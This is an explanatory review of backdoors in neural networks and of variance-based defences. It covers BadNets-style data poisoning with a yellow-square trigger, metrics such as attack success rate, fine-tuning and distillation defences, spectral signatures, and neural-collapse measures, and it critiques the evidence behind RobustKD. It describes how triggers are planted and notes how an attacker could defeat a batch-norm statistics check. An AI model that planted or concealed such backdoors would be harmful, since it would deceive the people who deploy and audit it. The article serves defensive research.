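# Reducing feature variance to suppress neural-network backdoors: measurement, mechanism and evidence

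## What is a backdoor, and what would it mean to remove one?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern or alteration that an attacker chose beforehand. On all other inputs the network works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025. A few defences use the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Some researchers report that a backdoor makes those numbers vary more, and that reducing the variation weakens the backdoor. Most of the experiments used image classifiers.

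### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first takes the pixel values, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last gives every class a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. The numbers the hidden layers compute are the image's features, or activations. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) divides such a network into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a vector of features, and a linear classifier. The linear classifier is the final layer, and it computes each class score as a weighted sum of those features.

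A neuron takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through a non-linear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero). A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same small block of weights, called a filter, at different positions in the image. A feature map is the grid of values that a channel produces for one image, although many papers use the term for all the channels of a layer. Batch normalisation re-centres and rescales each channel, using the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training and stored running averages of these statistics afterwards.

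### Planting a backdoor with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers started with 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs, labelled the altered copies "speed limit", and put them into the training data, which is called poisoning. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels, and in the altered photographs only the square predicts the label "speed limit", because the rest of the picture shows a stop sign. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near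 their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that recognises signs and one that detects the square, with a final step that overrides the sign recogniser whenever the square is present. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the customer specifies the architecture, and so has to train the detector into the weights of the sign network. In the last convolutional layer of one of their sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the picture contained the trigger.

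A patch is the simplest kind of trigger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that instead blend a faint second picture over the whole image, warp the image slightly, or generate a different pattern for every image. Attacks don't need false labels either. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels and the attacker manipulates how the network represents them.

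### Measuring the attack

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set, so 100 altered photographs in a set of 10,000 make a rate of 1%. Some papers divide by the number of clean examples instead. Dunnett and colleagues do this, so their 10% is about 9% of the whole set. The target class is the label the attacker wants the model to give triggered inputs, here "speed limit".

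Two further measures describe the finished network. Suppose a test set holds 100 clean photographs, of which 40 show stop signs, 40 show warning signs and 20 show speed-limit signs. The network classifies 93 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. A tester then adds the yellow square to the 80 stop and warning signs, and the network labels 76 of these "speed limit". The attack success rate (ASR) is 76/80, or 95%. The tester leaves out the 20 speed-limit signs because "speed limit" is the right answer for them. Including them would distort the ASR most after a successful defence. If the network then labelled only 4 of the 80 triggered signs "speed limit", the ASR would be 5%, but a tester who also counted, say, 18 correctly labelled speed-limit signs would report 22% (22 of 100).

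A network with a low ASR can still mislabel triggered images. Of the 76 triggered signs no longer labelled "speed limit", perhaps only 50 get their correct label, while the other 26 are stop signs labelled "warning" or warning signs labelled "stop". Recovery accuracy is the share of all triggered images that get their true label, here 50/80, or 62.5%. Dunnett and colleagues found only one defence in their survey whose proposers had measured recovery accuracy.

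Clean accuracy matters for a similar reason. A network that labels every picture "warning" has an ASR of zero but is useless. Yet Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defence papers at AI conferences report clean accuracy, while roughly 65% report ASR. At security conferences, the figures are about 39% and 80%. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. In a test set with 43 equally common kinds of sign, a loss of 25 percentage points on stop signs alone would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) documents a case on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One repair brought the ASR down to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

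### What the defender has to work with

A defender who holds the training data can search it for the poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a set of 10,000 photographs contains 100 stop signs with a yellow square and the wrong label. They may be hard to spot, but a defender who finds them can discard them and train again.

Many users have no such data. They download a finished network or pay someone else to train it. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed apply to a network after training. Researchers usually assume that the defender has the network and a few clean images, but no image with the trigger.

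Removing a backdoor is much harder when the defender has only clean images, which don't show what the trigger looks like. It could be a square, a tint, a slight warp or a pattern that differs from image to image. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that pushes many images into one class, but they have to assume something about the trigger's size or form. The defender also cannot measure the ASR without triggered images. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a defender can therefore tune a method's settings only to protect clean accuracy, and has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is still active. Researchers can check because they planted the backdoor, but a defence that needs this knowledge to choose its settings would be difficult to use outside the laboratory.

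Partial retraining offers limited protection. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American sign network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network derived in the same way from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before the transfer, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The attack grew stronger when they amplified these neurons, which is direct evidence that particular features can carry a backdoor from one network to another.

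### The baseline: fine-tuning on clean data

The obvious remedy is plain fine-tuning, which means training the whole network for a short time longer on the clean images with their correct labels. It takes little compute and needs no knowledge of the trigger, so a more elaborate defence is worth using only if it works better.

Fine-tuning on clean images defeats some backdoors, though there is a simple reason to doubt that it would. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean image contributes nothing to the network's errors on those images, so training on them does not directly change its weights. Min and colleagues tested fine-tuning against four attacks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, and found that the outcome depended heavily on the poisoning rate. Fine-tuning worked well at rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at lower rates. Against the patch attack from *BadNets* at a rate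 of 1%, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 99.83% and lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points. Averaged over the four attacks at rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ASR fell from 89.94% to 74.36%.

The researchers attribute this to the features. In plots for one of the attacks, the features of triggered images formed a separate cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%, but mixed with those of the target class at 1%. Two-dimensional plots of a single attack are weak evidence, but a second experiment supports the explanation better. When the researchers replaced the final layer with random weights and retrained only the feature extractor, the average ASR at the low poisoning rates dropped to 15.11%, although clean accuracy also fell by almost three points.

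Plain fine-tuning is nevertheless hard to beat. Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 defences in 122,236 experiments, with eight attacks, three datasets and four network architectures. Among the methods that adjust weights, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly improved on plain fine-tuning in typical ASR and in recovery of the correct label, and both lost some clean accuracy. FT-SAM looks for weights that still work when changed slightly. SAU generates stand-ins for triggered images and trains the network to classify them correctly. The share of poisoned data made little difference to most of the eight methods that the benchmark examined most closely. Plain fine-tuning was not one of those eight, so this does not contradict the result of Min and colleagues.

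Knowledge distillation is another way to use clean images, and the variance hypothesis grew out of it. A student network, often a smaller one, is trained to imitate a teacher. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student matches the teacher's class probabilities, usually together with the true labels. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that the probabilities contain more information than a label. For example, high values for both "stop" and "warning" suggest an image close to the boundary between the two classes. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, so the method spreads the probabilities out by dividing each score z by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. Class i then receives probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). In feature-based distillation,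 the student imitates the teacher's hidden features, either in addition to the probabilities or instead of them. A backdoor can also pass from teacher to student. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, uploaded a backdoored network to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account and distilled it, and the trigger still worked on the student. How much of the backdoor survives depends on the attack. For one teacher and student on CIFAR-100, the student's ASR was about 96%, 75% and 22% under three attacks, and the two attacks with the higher rates were designed to survive a transfer between networks.

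### Suppressing a backdoor and removing it

An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% after a defence shows that the network no longer responds to that trigger on the tested images with its current weights. The backdoor is then suppressed under test. Removal is a stronger claim because it means that nothing of the learned association is left, so the network would respond to the trigger, to variants of it and to further training much as if it had never been backdoored.

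The difference arises because the classifier has two parts. A defence could stop the final layer from using the neurons that detect the yellow square but leave those neurons intact. The ASR would then be low, but a small later change to the final layer could make it high again. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that this is a practical concern with several leading defences.

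### Variance, and the hypothesis

Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its mean. For n numbers a₁, …, aₙ with mean ā, it is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(a) = [(a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (aₙ − ā)²] / n

If a neuron outputs 0 for three ordinary photographs and 8 for a fourth that has a yellow square, its mean output is 2 and its variance is (4 + 4 + 4 + 36)/4 = 12. Over the three ordinary photographs alone, the variance is 0. The result therefore depends heavily on which numbers go into the formula. Researchers have used one feature's values across many images, the values inside a single image's feature map, or the distances of a class's examples from their class mean.

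Chen and colleagues report that feature variance was markedly larger in backdoored networks than in normal ones. Their defence, RobustKD, reduces the variance of the teacher's features before the student learns from them. It is based on the hypotheses that a backdoor raises the variance of a network's features and that reducing this variance weakens the backdoor. Either could be true without the other. A fall in attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to establish the second, because RobustKD also uses clean images and their correct labels, as fine-tuning does, and these might account for some or all of the improvement. To test whether reducing the variance helps, an experiment has to compare two procedures that differ only in that step.

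## How is the spread of a network's features measured?

Suppose a tester passes N inputs through a network and records p numbers for each at one layer. The results form a table with N rows, one per input, and p columns, one per feature. The tester can apply the variance formula down a column, along a row, to the whole table, or to the rows that share a label.

### Across-input variance

Write hᵢⱼ for the value of feature j on input i, and μⱼ for the mean of that feature over all N inputs. The across-input variance of feature j is

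Vⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ − μⱼ)²

If a neuron outputs 8 when a photograph contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise, the variance of its output is 0 when either none or all of the photographs contain the square, and 16 when half of them do.

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, also measure variance across inputs, but for pixels. They train a small network on the suspect dataset. For each class, they then pick the 20 images that the network classifies correctly with the highest probability. They expect these to be mostly poisoned, because a simple network learns a simple trigger easily. A fixed trigger puts similar values in the same place in every poisoned image, so low-variance pixels show where it is. In RobustKD, the distillation defence of Chen and colleagues, high variance is the warning sign. The two ideas are compatible because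 one concerns pixels in poisoned images and the other hidden features.

### Total variance and the top principal direction

A layer with p features has p across-input variances. Their sum, the total variance, equals the average squared distance between an input's feature vector and the mean vector. Statisticians usually calculate it from the covariance matrix S, a p-by-p table whose entry for features j and k is the average of (hᵢⱼ − μⱼ)(hᵢₖ − μₖ) over inputs i. The diagonal entries of S are the individual variances, so the total variance is the sum of the diagonal, called the trace and written tr(S).

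Features can also vary together. A direction in feature space is a weighted combination of the features, given by a vector v of length 1. The variance along it is vᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix of the features. The top principal direction has the largest variance, which equals the largest eigenvalue of S, written λ₁.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this direction to find poisoned training examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label, subtracts their mean feature vector μ from each, and computes the top principal direction v. Each example then receives an outlier score:

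τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The scores average to the variance λ₁, so each score measures how much one example contributes to it. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones. After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

The method relies on the poisoned examples forming a separate group. Suppose a fraction ε of the images labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a yellow square, and that their mean feature vector lies at a distance d from the mean of the genuine speed-limit signs. Along the line between the two means, this gap alone contributes a variance of ε(1 − ε)d². Tran and colleagues prove that a cut-off on the score misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group if

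d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 5% of the label's examples poisoned, d has to be at least about 11σ, and the gap then contributes 5.7σ². The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller gaps.

Total variance is a much weaker test for such a group. In a layer with 64 independent features that each have a variance of 1, a gap of this size would raise the total variance by only 9%, from 64 to 69.7, but would raise the variance along the line between the means from 1 to 6.7. Tran and colleagues similarly found that neither the lengths of the feature vectors nor their projections onto a random direction separated the two groups well enough.

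However, the method needs the poisoned examples. A defender who has only clean images can still compute λ₁, but there is no second group to find. Tran and colleagues also describe their tabulated singular values inconsistently, once as those of the centred feature matrix and once as those of its covariance matrix. This matters because a singular value of the feature matrix must be squared and divided by N to give a variance, so if it doubles while N stays the same, the variance quadruples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process program code.

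### Variance within and between classes

Features vary partly because the inputs belong to different classes, which is what a classifier needs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, separate this part from the rest. For C classes with equal numbers of examples, let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G the mean over all examples. The within-class covariance W and the between-class covariance B are

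W = average over all examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

and they add up to the total, S = W + B. The within-class variance is tr(W), the average squared distance of an example from the mean of its own class.

A small example with two features helps compare the measures. Four stop signs have the features (2, 2), (2, 8), (4, 2) and (4, 8), and four warning signs have (6, 2), (6, 8), (8, 2) and (8, 8). The class means are (3, 5) and (7, 5). The first feature has a within-class variance of 1 and a between-class variance of 4. The second has a within-class variance of 9 and a between-class variance of 0, so it varies widely but does not help tell the classes apart.

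In poisoned data, the result also depends on which label the tester uses. For example, a stop sign with a yellow square carries the training label "speed limit". These triggered images increase the within-class variance of the speed-limit class if the tester groups images by training label, or of the stop-sign class if the tester groups them by true content.

### NC1 and its competing formulas

Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer features of each class gathered ever more closely around the class mean, while the class means moved towards equal distances and equal angles from one another. They named this neural collapse. NC1 is the first of its four properties, the shrinking of within-class variance, and they measured it as

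NC1 = tr(W B†)/C

where B† is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of B. Dividing by a matrix normally means multiplying by its inverse, but B usually has none. The means of C classes differ in at most C − 1 directions, and a layer often has more features than that. The pseudo-inverse inverts B in the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. In the example with the road signs, it turns the between-class variance of 4 into 1/4 and leaves the 0 at 0, so NC1 is (1 × 1/4 + 9 × 0)/2 = 0.125. Papyan and colleagues describe the trace as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio: it expresses the variation within classes (the noise) in units of the separation between them (the signal), which makes different stages of training comparable.

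Many later papers replace this with a ratio of traces, tr(W)/tr(B), which needs no inverse. *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) credits this version to Tirer and colleagues (2023), and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses it under the name NC1. Some papers still use the original, including *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). In the road-sign example, the ratio of traces is 10/4 = 2.5, twenty times the original measure, mostly because it fully counts the second feature, which the pseudo-inverse leaves out.

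The choice of measure can determine whether the spread appears to rise or fall during training. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and split the within-class variance into two parts. The part in the directions that separate the class means fell steadily, while the part in all other directions kept rising. Two teams could therefore both report "NC1" for the same network and disagree about whether its features were collapsing.

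Both departures from the original formula occur in research on backdoors. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studies backdoors in language models that reason in hidden vectors, cites Papyan and colleagues for its NC1 but uses a ratio of traces, dividing the trace of each class's within-class covariance by tr(B) and averaging over the classes. Gu, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, print the formula as tr(W Bᵀ)/C, with a transpose where the original has a pseudo-inverse. B is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing, and the printed formula multiplies by the between-class covariance instead of dividing by it. For the road signs, it gives 2 instead of 0.125. If the class means were twice as far apart, the original measure would fall to about 0.03, but the printed one would rise to 8. The paper describes NC1 as the spread within classes relative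 to the spread between them, so the superscript T is probably a misprint for the dagger. Comparing the paper's values with those of other studies still requires checking the code.

The original formula has a practical weakness. B has many eigenvalues that should be exactly zero but come out slightly above it because of rounding, and the software has to decide which ones to discard. Even genuine eigenvalues can be tiny. In the ResNet-50 of Xu and Liu, the 999th was about 0.002, and inverting such a number makes NC1 very large. They propose a Variability Collapse Index (VCI) that inverts the total covariance instead:

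VCI = 1 − tr(S†B)/rank(B)

Here rank(B) is the number of independent directions in which the class means differ. VCI is 0 when every example lies at its class mean, and 0.2 for the road signs. For layers with many features, *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends another measure, which compares the classes in pairs by dividing their average variance by the squared distance between their means and so avoids matrices.

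### Within-input variance

The tester can also take one input at a time and ask how much the numbers in its feature map differ from one another. If input i has p values with mean mᵢ, its within-input variance is

Uᵢ = (1/p) Σⱼ (hᵢⱼ − mᵢ)²

A map with one strong response and zeros elsewhere has a high within-input variance, and a uniform map has none. This is a different property from across-input variance, and either can be zero while the other is large:

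| Features of the first input | Features of the second input | Across-input variance, per feature | Within-input variance, per input | Variance of all eight values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 8) | (0, 0, 0, 8) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (6, 6, 6, 6) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last column shows the variance a program computes over a whole batch when the user doesn't specify an axis. This variance mixes differences between inputs with differences between features.

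RobustKD minimises the loss Var(F′), where F′ denotes the teacher's modified features. Chen and colleagues define Var only as "the variance operation", but they seem to mean within-input variance. Their supporting experiment gives one variance for each of 100 images, and their explanation is that a backdoored network concentrates on a particular region of the image. If this reading is right, RobustKD and studies of neural collapse measure different things. A penalty on within-input variance would flatten each feature map, but it would not by itself bring the features of images in the same class closer together. In the second row of the table, the penalty would already be zero, although the two inputs have quite different features.

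### The effect of scale

Most of these numbers can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Because ReLU only replaces negative values with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its added constant by three multiplies its output by three. Dividing its outgoing weights by three then gives the next layer the same input as before. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this property to construct infinitely many networks that have different weights but behave identically.

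Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 0, 0 and 8 on four images, which gives a variance of 12. Tripling its outputs raises the variance ninefold, to 108, and dividing the next layer's weights for that neuron by three keeps every prediction the same. The reverse operation would reduce the variance by 89%, again without changing any prediction, including the response to a trigger. A fall in raw variance is therefore not evidence on its own that a backdoor has become weaker.

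A ReLU layer allows this rescaling for all its neurons together or for each one separately. The table shows how each measure changes, using the road signs as an example.

| Measure | Value for the road signs | All features × 3 | One feature × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across-input variance, Vⱼ | 5 and 9 | × 9 | × 9 for that feature |
| Total variance, tr(S) | 14 | × 9 | can change |
| Variance along the top direction, λ₁ | 9 | × 9 | can change |
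| Within-class variance, tr(W) | 10 | × 9 | can change |
| Within-input variance, Uᵢ | 3.5 on average | × 9 | can change |
| Ratio of traces, tr(W)/tr(B) | 2.5 | unchanged | can change |
| Original NC1, tr(W B†)/C | 0.125 | unchanged | can change |
| Formula with the transpose, tr(W Bᵀ)/C | 2 | × 81 | can change |
| VCI | 0.2 | unchanged | unchanged |

Rescaling a single feature can greatly change the ratio of traces. Tripling the second feature of the road signs raises the ratio from 2.5 to 20.5, although that feature does nothing to separate the classes. The original NC1 stays at 0.125 in this example, but rescaling can change it too. If two classes differ equally in two features with equal and independent noise, tripling one of the features raises NC1 by 64%. Rescaling does not affect VCI because, as Xu and Liu show, VCI depends only on how well a linear classifier could fit the labels,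 and such a classifier can compensate for any invertible linear change of the features.

A scale-invariant measure can still change when the network's function does not. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats scale invariance as desirable but not essential in a measure, since rescaling is only one of many ways to alter a network's weights without altering its function. Xu and Liu prove a related result for features: if a layer has more features than there are classes, its within-class variance can be made arbitrarily large in directions that the final layer does not use, without changing the loss or the class means. The ratio of traces would then grow without limit while the class scores stayed the same.

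Batch normalisation doesn't make raw variance comparable between networks. It standardises each channel, then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. Tripling the weights just before it doesn't change its output, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that the next layer then needs no compensating change. But if a ReLU follows, tripling γ and β and dividing the next layer's weights by three still increases the variance ninefold without changing the network's output.

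Batch normalisation can also hide a real difference in variance between clean and triggered images. In training mode, it gives any channel that varies within the batch a variance of about γ². A batch of triggered images would then show the same variance after normalisation as a batch of clean ones, whatever the trigger did to the channel beforehand. The tester has to switch the network to evaluation mode, which normalises with stored averages and so preserves the difference.

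### What a study has to report

A variance is hard to interpret unless the study states which layer it measured and whether it took the values before or after the ReLU. A neuron with values of −6 and −2 on two clean images has a variance of 4 before the ReLU and 0 after it. Some defences use the values before the ReLU, for example to compute their entropy. The choice of layer matters too. Tran and colleagues could remove poisoned examples using many of the later layers of their network, but found the signal in the raw pixels too weak for this.

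The study also has to describe the inputs. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports an experiment in which the triggered images of one class formed a visibly tighter group than the clean images of either class, but it does not quantify the difference. Such a tight group can still raise the variance of a mixed sample, because it lies far from the clean images. The increase depends on the proportion of triggered images, ε. If the gap d between the groups stays the same, the contribution ε(1 − ε)d² is about 25 times as large in an equal mixture as in a sample with 1% triggered images. The spread can also differ between training and test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that features can collapse on the training set without doing so on the test set.

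Normalisation covers the axis along which variance is computed, any division by a reference quantity, and any adjustment for the number of features. Duplicating every neuron in a layer and halving the outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the total variance. *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023) divides NC1 by the number of neurons in the layer to compare networks of different widths, which gives another scale. Some software divides by N − 1 instead of the number of values, N, so the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 have a variance of 16 instead of 12.

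The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. The hundred random CIFAR-100 images that Chen and colleagues used are plenty for an average within-input variance but, with only about one per class, too few for within-class variance. With exactly one image per class, the within-class variance is zero by definition, because each image is its own class mean. VCI can also be misleading when there are fewer inputs than features. A linear classifier can then usually fit the labels perfectly, and when it does, VCI is zero however noisy the features are.

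A network's measured variance has to be compared with that of other networks. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* reports that the degree and speed of collapse differ so much between architectures and datasets that the researchers could not set a general threshold for detecting a backdoor. The natural comparison is with clean networks of the same architecture, trained on the same data for the same number of epochs (passes through the training set). Several clean networks are needed, because each random seed gives different starting weights and therefore somewhat different features. If five clean networks had total variances between 40 and 70, a backdoored network at 65 would be unremarkable, but a paper that compared it only with the clean network at 40 could make it look unusual.

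## Does a backdoor increase feature variance?

A backdoor can raise a feature's variance by moving triggered images away from clean ones. The size of the increase then depends on how many triggered images the sample contains, and a sample with none should show no increase.

### The variance of a mixture

In a sample of images, a share p contains the trigger. On the clean images, a neuron's output has mean m and variance s². The trigger raises the output by D on average, so the mean on triggered images is m + D. We assume the variance there is also s². The mean over the whole sample is m + pD, which is pD above the clean mean and (1 − p)D below the triggered mean.

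For any group of numbers, the average squared distance from a fixed point equals the group's variance plus the squared distance between its mean and that point. Measured from the mean of the whole sample, this gives s² + p²D² for the clean images and s² + (1 − p)²D² for the triggered ones. Weighting the two by their shares gives the variance of the sample:

V = (1 − p)(s² + p²D²) + p(s² + (1 − p)²D²) = s² + p(1 − p)D²

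D is the trigger shift for this neuron. With s = 1 and D = 10, the formula gives:

| Share of triggered images, p | Variance, V |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.99 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 100% | 1 |

The variance almost doubles when one image in a hundred has the trigger, and rises tenfold when one in ten does. When every image has the trigger, all the outputs and their mean are 10 higher, so the variance is 1 again. The formula therefore predicts an increase only when the images are a mix of clean and triggered.

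If the triggered images have a different variance, t², the overall variance is (1 − p)s² + pt² + p(1 − p)D². This exceeds the clean variance whenever (1 − p)D² is greater than s² − t². When few images are triggered, a shift slightly larger than s is enough to raise the variance, even if the neuron responds identically to every triggered image (t = 0).

### Which neurons shift

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same model to real networks. It treats each neuron's values before the ReLU as a mixture of two bell curves, one for clean data and one for poisoned data, with the poisoned curve weighted by the poisoning rate. A neuron counts as a backdoor neuron if removing it makes the network much better at giving triggered images their true labels. This definition doesn't involve variance, so the link to variance is a finding rather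 than a consequence of the definition.

The researchers ran 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with and without the trigger through a backdoored ResNet-18. The two distributions were far apart in a typical backdoor neuron but nearly the same in an ordinary neuron. D is therefore close to zero for most neurons and large for a few, so the layer's total variance may barely change.

The shift comes from training, not from the trigger's appearance. In *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) passed the same CIFAR-10 images, with the same trigger added, through a clean and a backdoored ResNet-18. The trigger barely changed the distribution for a neuron in the second-to-last layer of the clean network but clearly moved it in the backdoored one. The plots show only one neuron, so they don't measure how common the effect is.

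Li and colleagues also note that a patch usually makes the images of a class less varied, because it covers pixels that differ between images with the same pattern, while a trigger that is added to the pixel values leaves their variance unchanged. If a neuron takes a weighted sum of independent, equally noisy pixels, its output would therefore vary as much across triggered images alone as across clean ones, or less. Deeper neurons compute more complicated functions, so their variance across triggered images could be higher or lower.

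In the last layer, a successful backdoor can even reduce the total variance. Imagine a fully collapsed network in which every image lies exactly at its class mean, the classes are equally common, and all class means lie at a distance r from the overall mean. The total variance on clean images is r². Triggered images land on the mean of the target class, which is also at distance r from the old overall mean. Adding them leaves the average squared distance from that point at r² but moves the overall mean by pr towards the target class. The total variance becomes

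r² − p²r² = (1 − p²)r²

The total variance at the end of the network is 1% lower when 10% of the images are triggered than when none are, 25% lower when half are, and zero when all are. The same backdoor could therefore raise the variance of a detector neuron in a middle layer while lowering the total variance at the end of the network.

### A trace in the stored averages

A defender with only clean images cannot observe the mixture directly, but the running averages that batch normalisation stores may reflect it. If the training data contained triggered images, the stored mean and variance cover both clean and triggered images. For the detector neuron with s = 1 and D = 10, training at a poisoning rate of 10% would give a stored variance of about 10 and a stored mean 1 above the clean mean, while clean images passed through the finished network would have a variance of 1.

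Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two bell curves it is

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − 1/2

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance on clean images and μ₂ and σ₂² are the stored values. It is zero when they agree. The detector neuron scores about 0.75 at a poisoning rate of 10% and 0.10 at 1%, so the trace is fainter at low rates. Because the comparison uses the network's own records, it needs no clean network as a reference.

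An attacker who supplies the whole network could defeat the test by recomputing the stored averages on clean images before publishing the network, which would remove the mismatch. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their methods work only if the trigger changes the activations of the backdoor neurons and barely changes those of the others. When the test succeeds, the inflated variance is in the stored averages, and the features of clean images need not vary more than usual.

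### The observation behind RobustKD

This line of work began with the more general claim that backdoors increase feature variance. Chen and colleagues calculated a feature variance for each of 100 random CIFAR-100 images, in normal networks and in networks with one of three backdoors. The backdoors came from the BadNets patch attack and from two attacks built to survive transfer to another network, the latent backdoor attack (LBA) and CKD. All three backdoored networks had markedly larger variances than the normal ones, and the researchers put the typical increase at 30% or more.

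They do not state whether the 100 images carried triggers. The phrase "random examples" suggests clean images, but their explanation is that a backdoored network concentrates on the part of the image with the trigger, which a clean image lacks. This matters because the defence lowers the variance of features computed from clean images. If the excess variance exists only on triggered images, this step would have nothing abnormal to correct.

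If the researchers measured within-input variance, as seems likely, the mixture formula still applies, with the values of a feature map in place of the images. Suppose a share q of the map's values comes from trigger-detecting neurons, and the trigger raises these values by D above the rest. The within-input variance then rises by q(1 − q)D². If the other values have a variance of 1 and q is 1%, a shift of 5.5 is enough to raise the variance by 30%. On a clean image the detectors do not activate, so the increase disappears. Within-input variance on triggered images therefore best fits both the reported number and the explanation, but confirming this would require checking the researchers' released code.

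Chen and colleagues also do not report how many networks they trained for the comparison. A 30% difference in raw variance corresponds to a difference of only 14% in the scale of the features, and two normal networks could differ by this much if their training differed in ways unrelated to backdoors. Training did differ for two of the three attacks. CKD pushes chosen neurons towards a fixed value when the trigger is present, and LBA uses a special loss to tie the trigger to features in the middle of the network. Some of the extra variance may come from these changes, and a backdoor planted only by poisoning the data might show less of it. The BadNets result is more informative here because BadNets only poisons the data.

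A later experiment in the same paper suggests that a backdoor can work without high variance. The researchers added a penalty on feature variance to CKD, and the resulting teacher still had an attack success rate of 90.56%. They do not report how far the penalty reduced the variance, so the backdoor may still have left some excess variance.

Chen and colleagues also treat the success of their defence as evidence that backdoors raise variance, but the defence could work even if backdoors left variance unchanged.

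### Where the idea of disorder came from

The RobustKD paper claims that activations in a backdoored network become "disorderly" as they pass through the layers, and uses variance to measure this disorder. For the claim it cites *Linkbreaker* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which is by a different research group. The *Linkbreaker* abstract makes a more specific claim, that an attack creates a link between the trigger and a cluster of neurons. The defence identifies this cluster by checking neurons for consistency, then lets the network make its predictions with the remaining neurons. The abstract mentions neither disorder nor variance.

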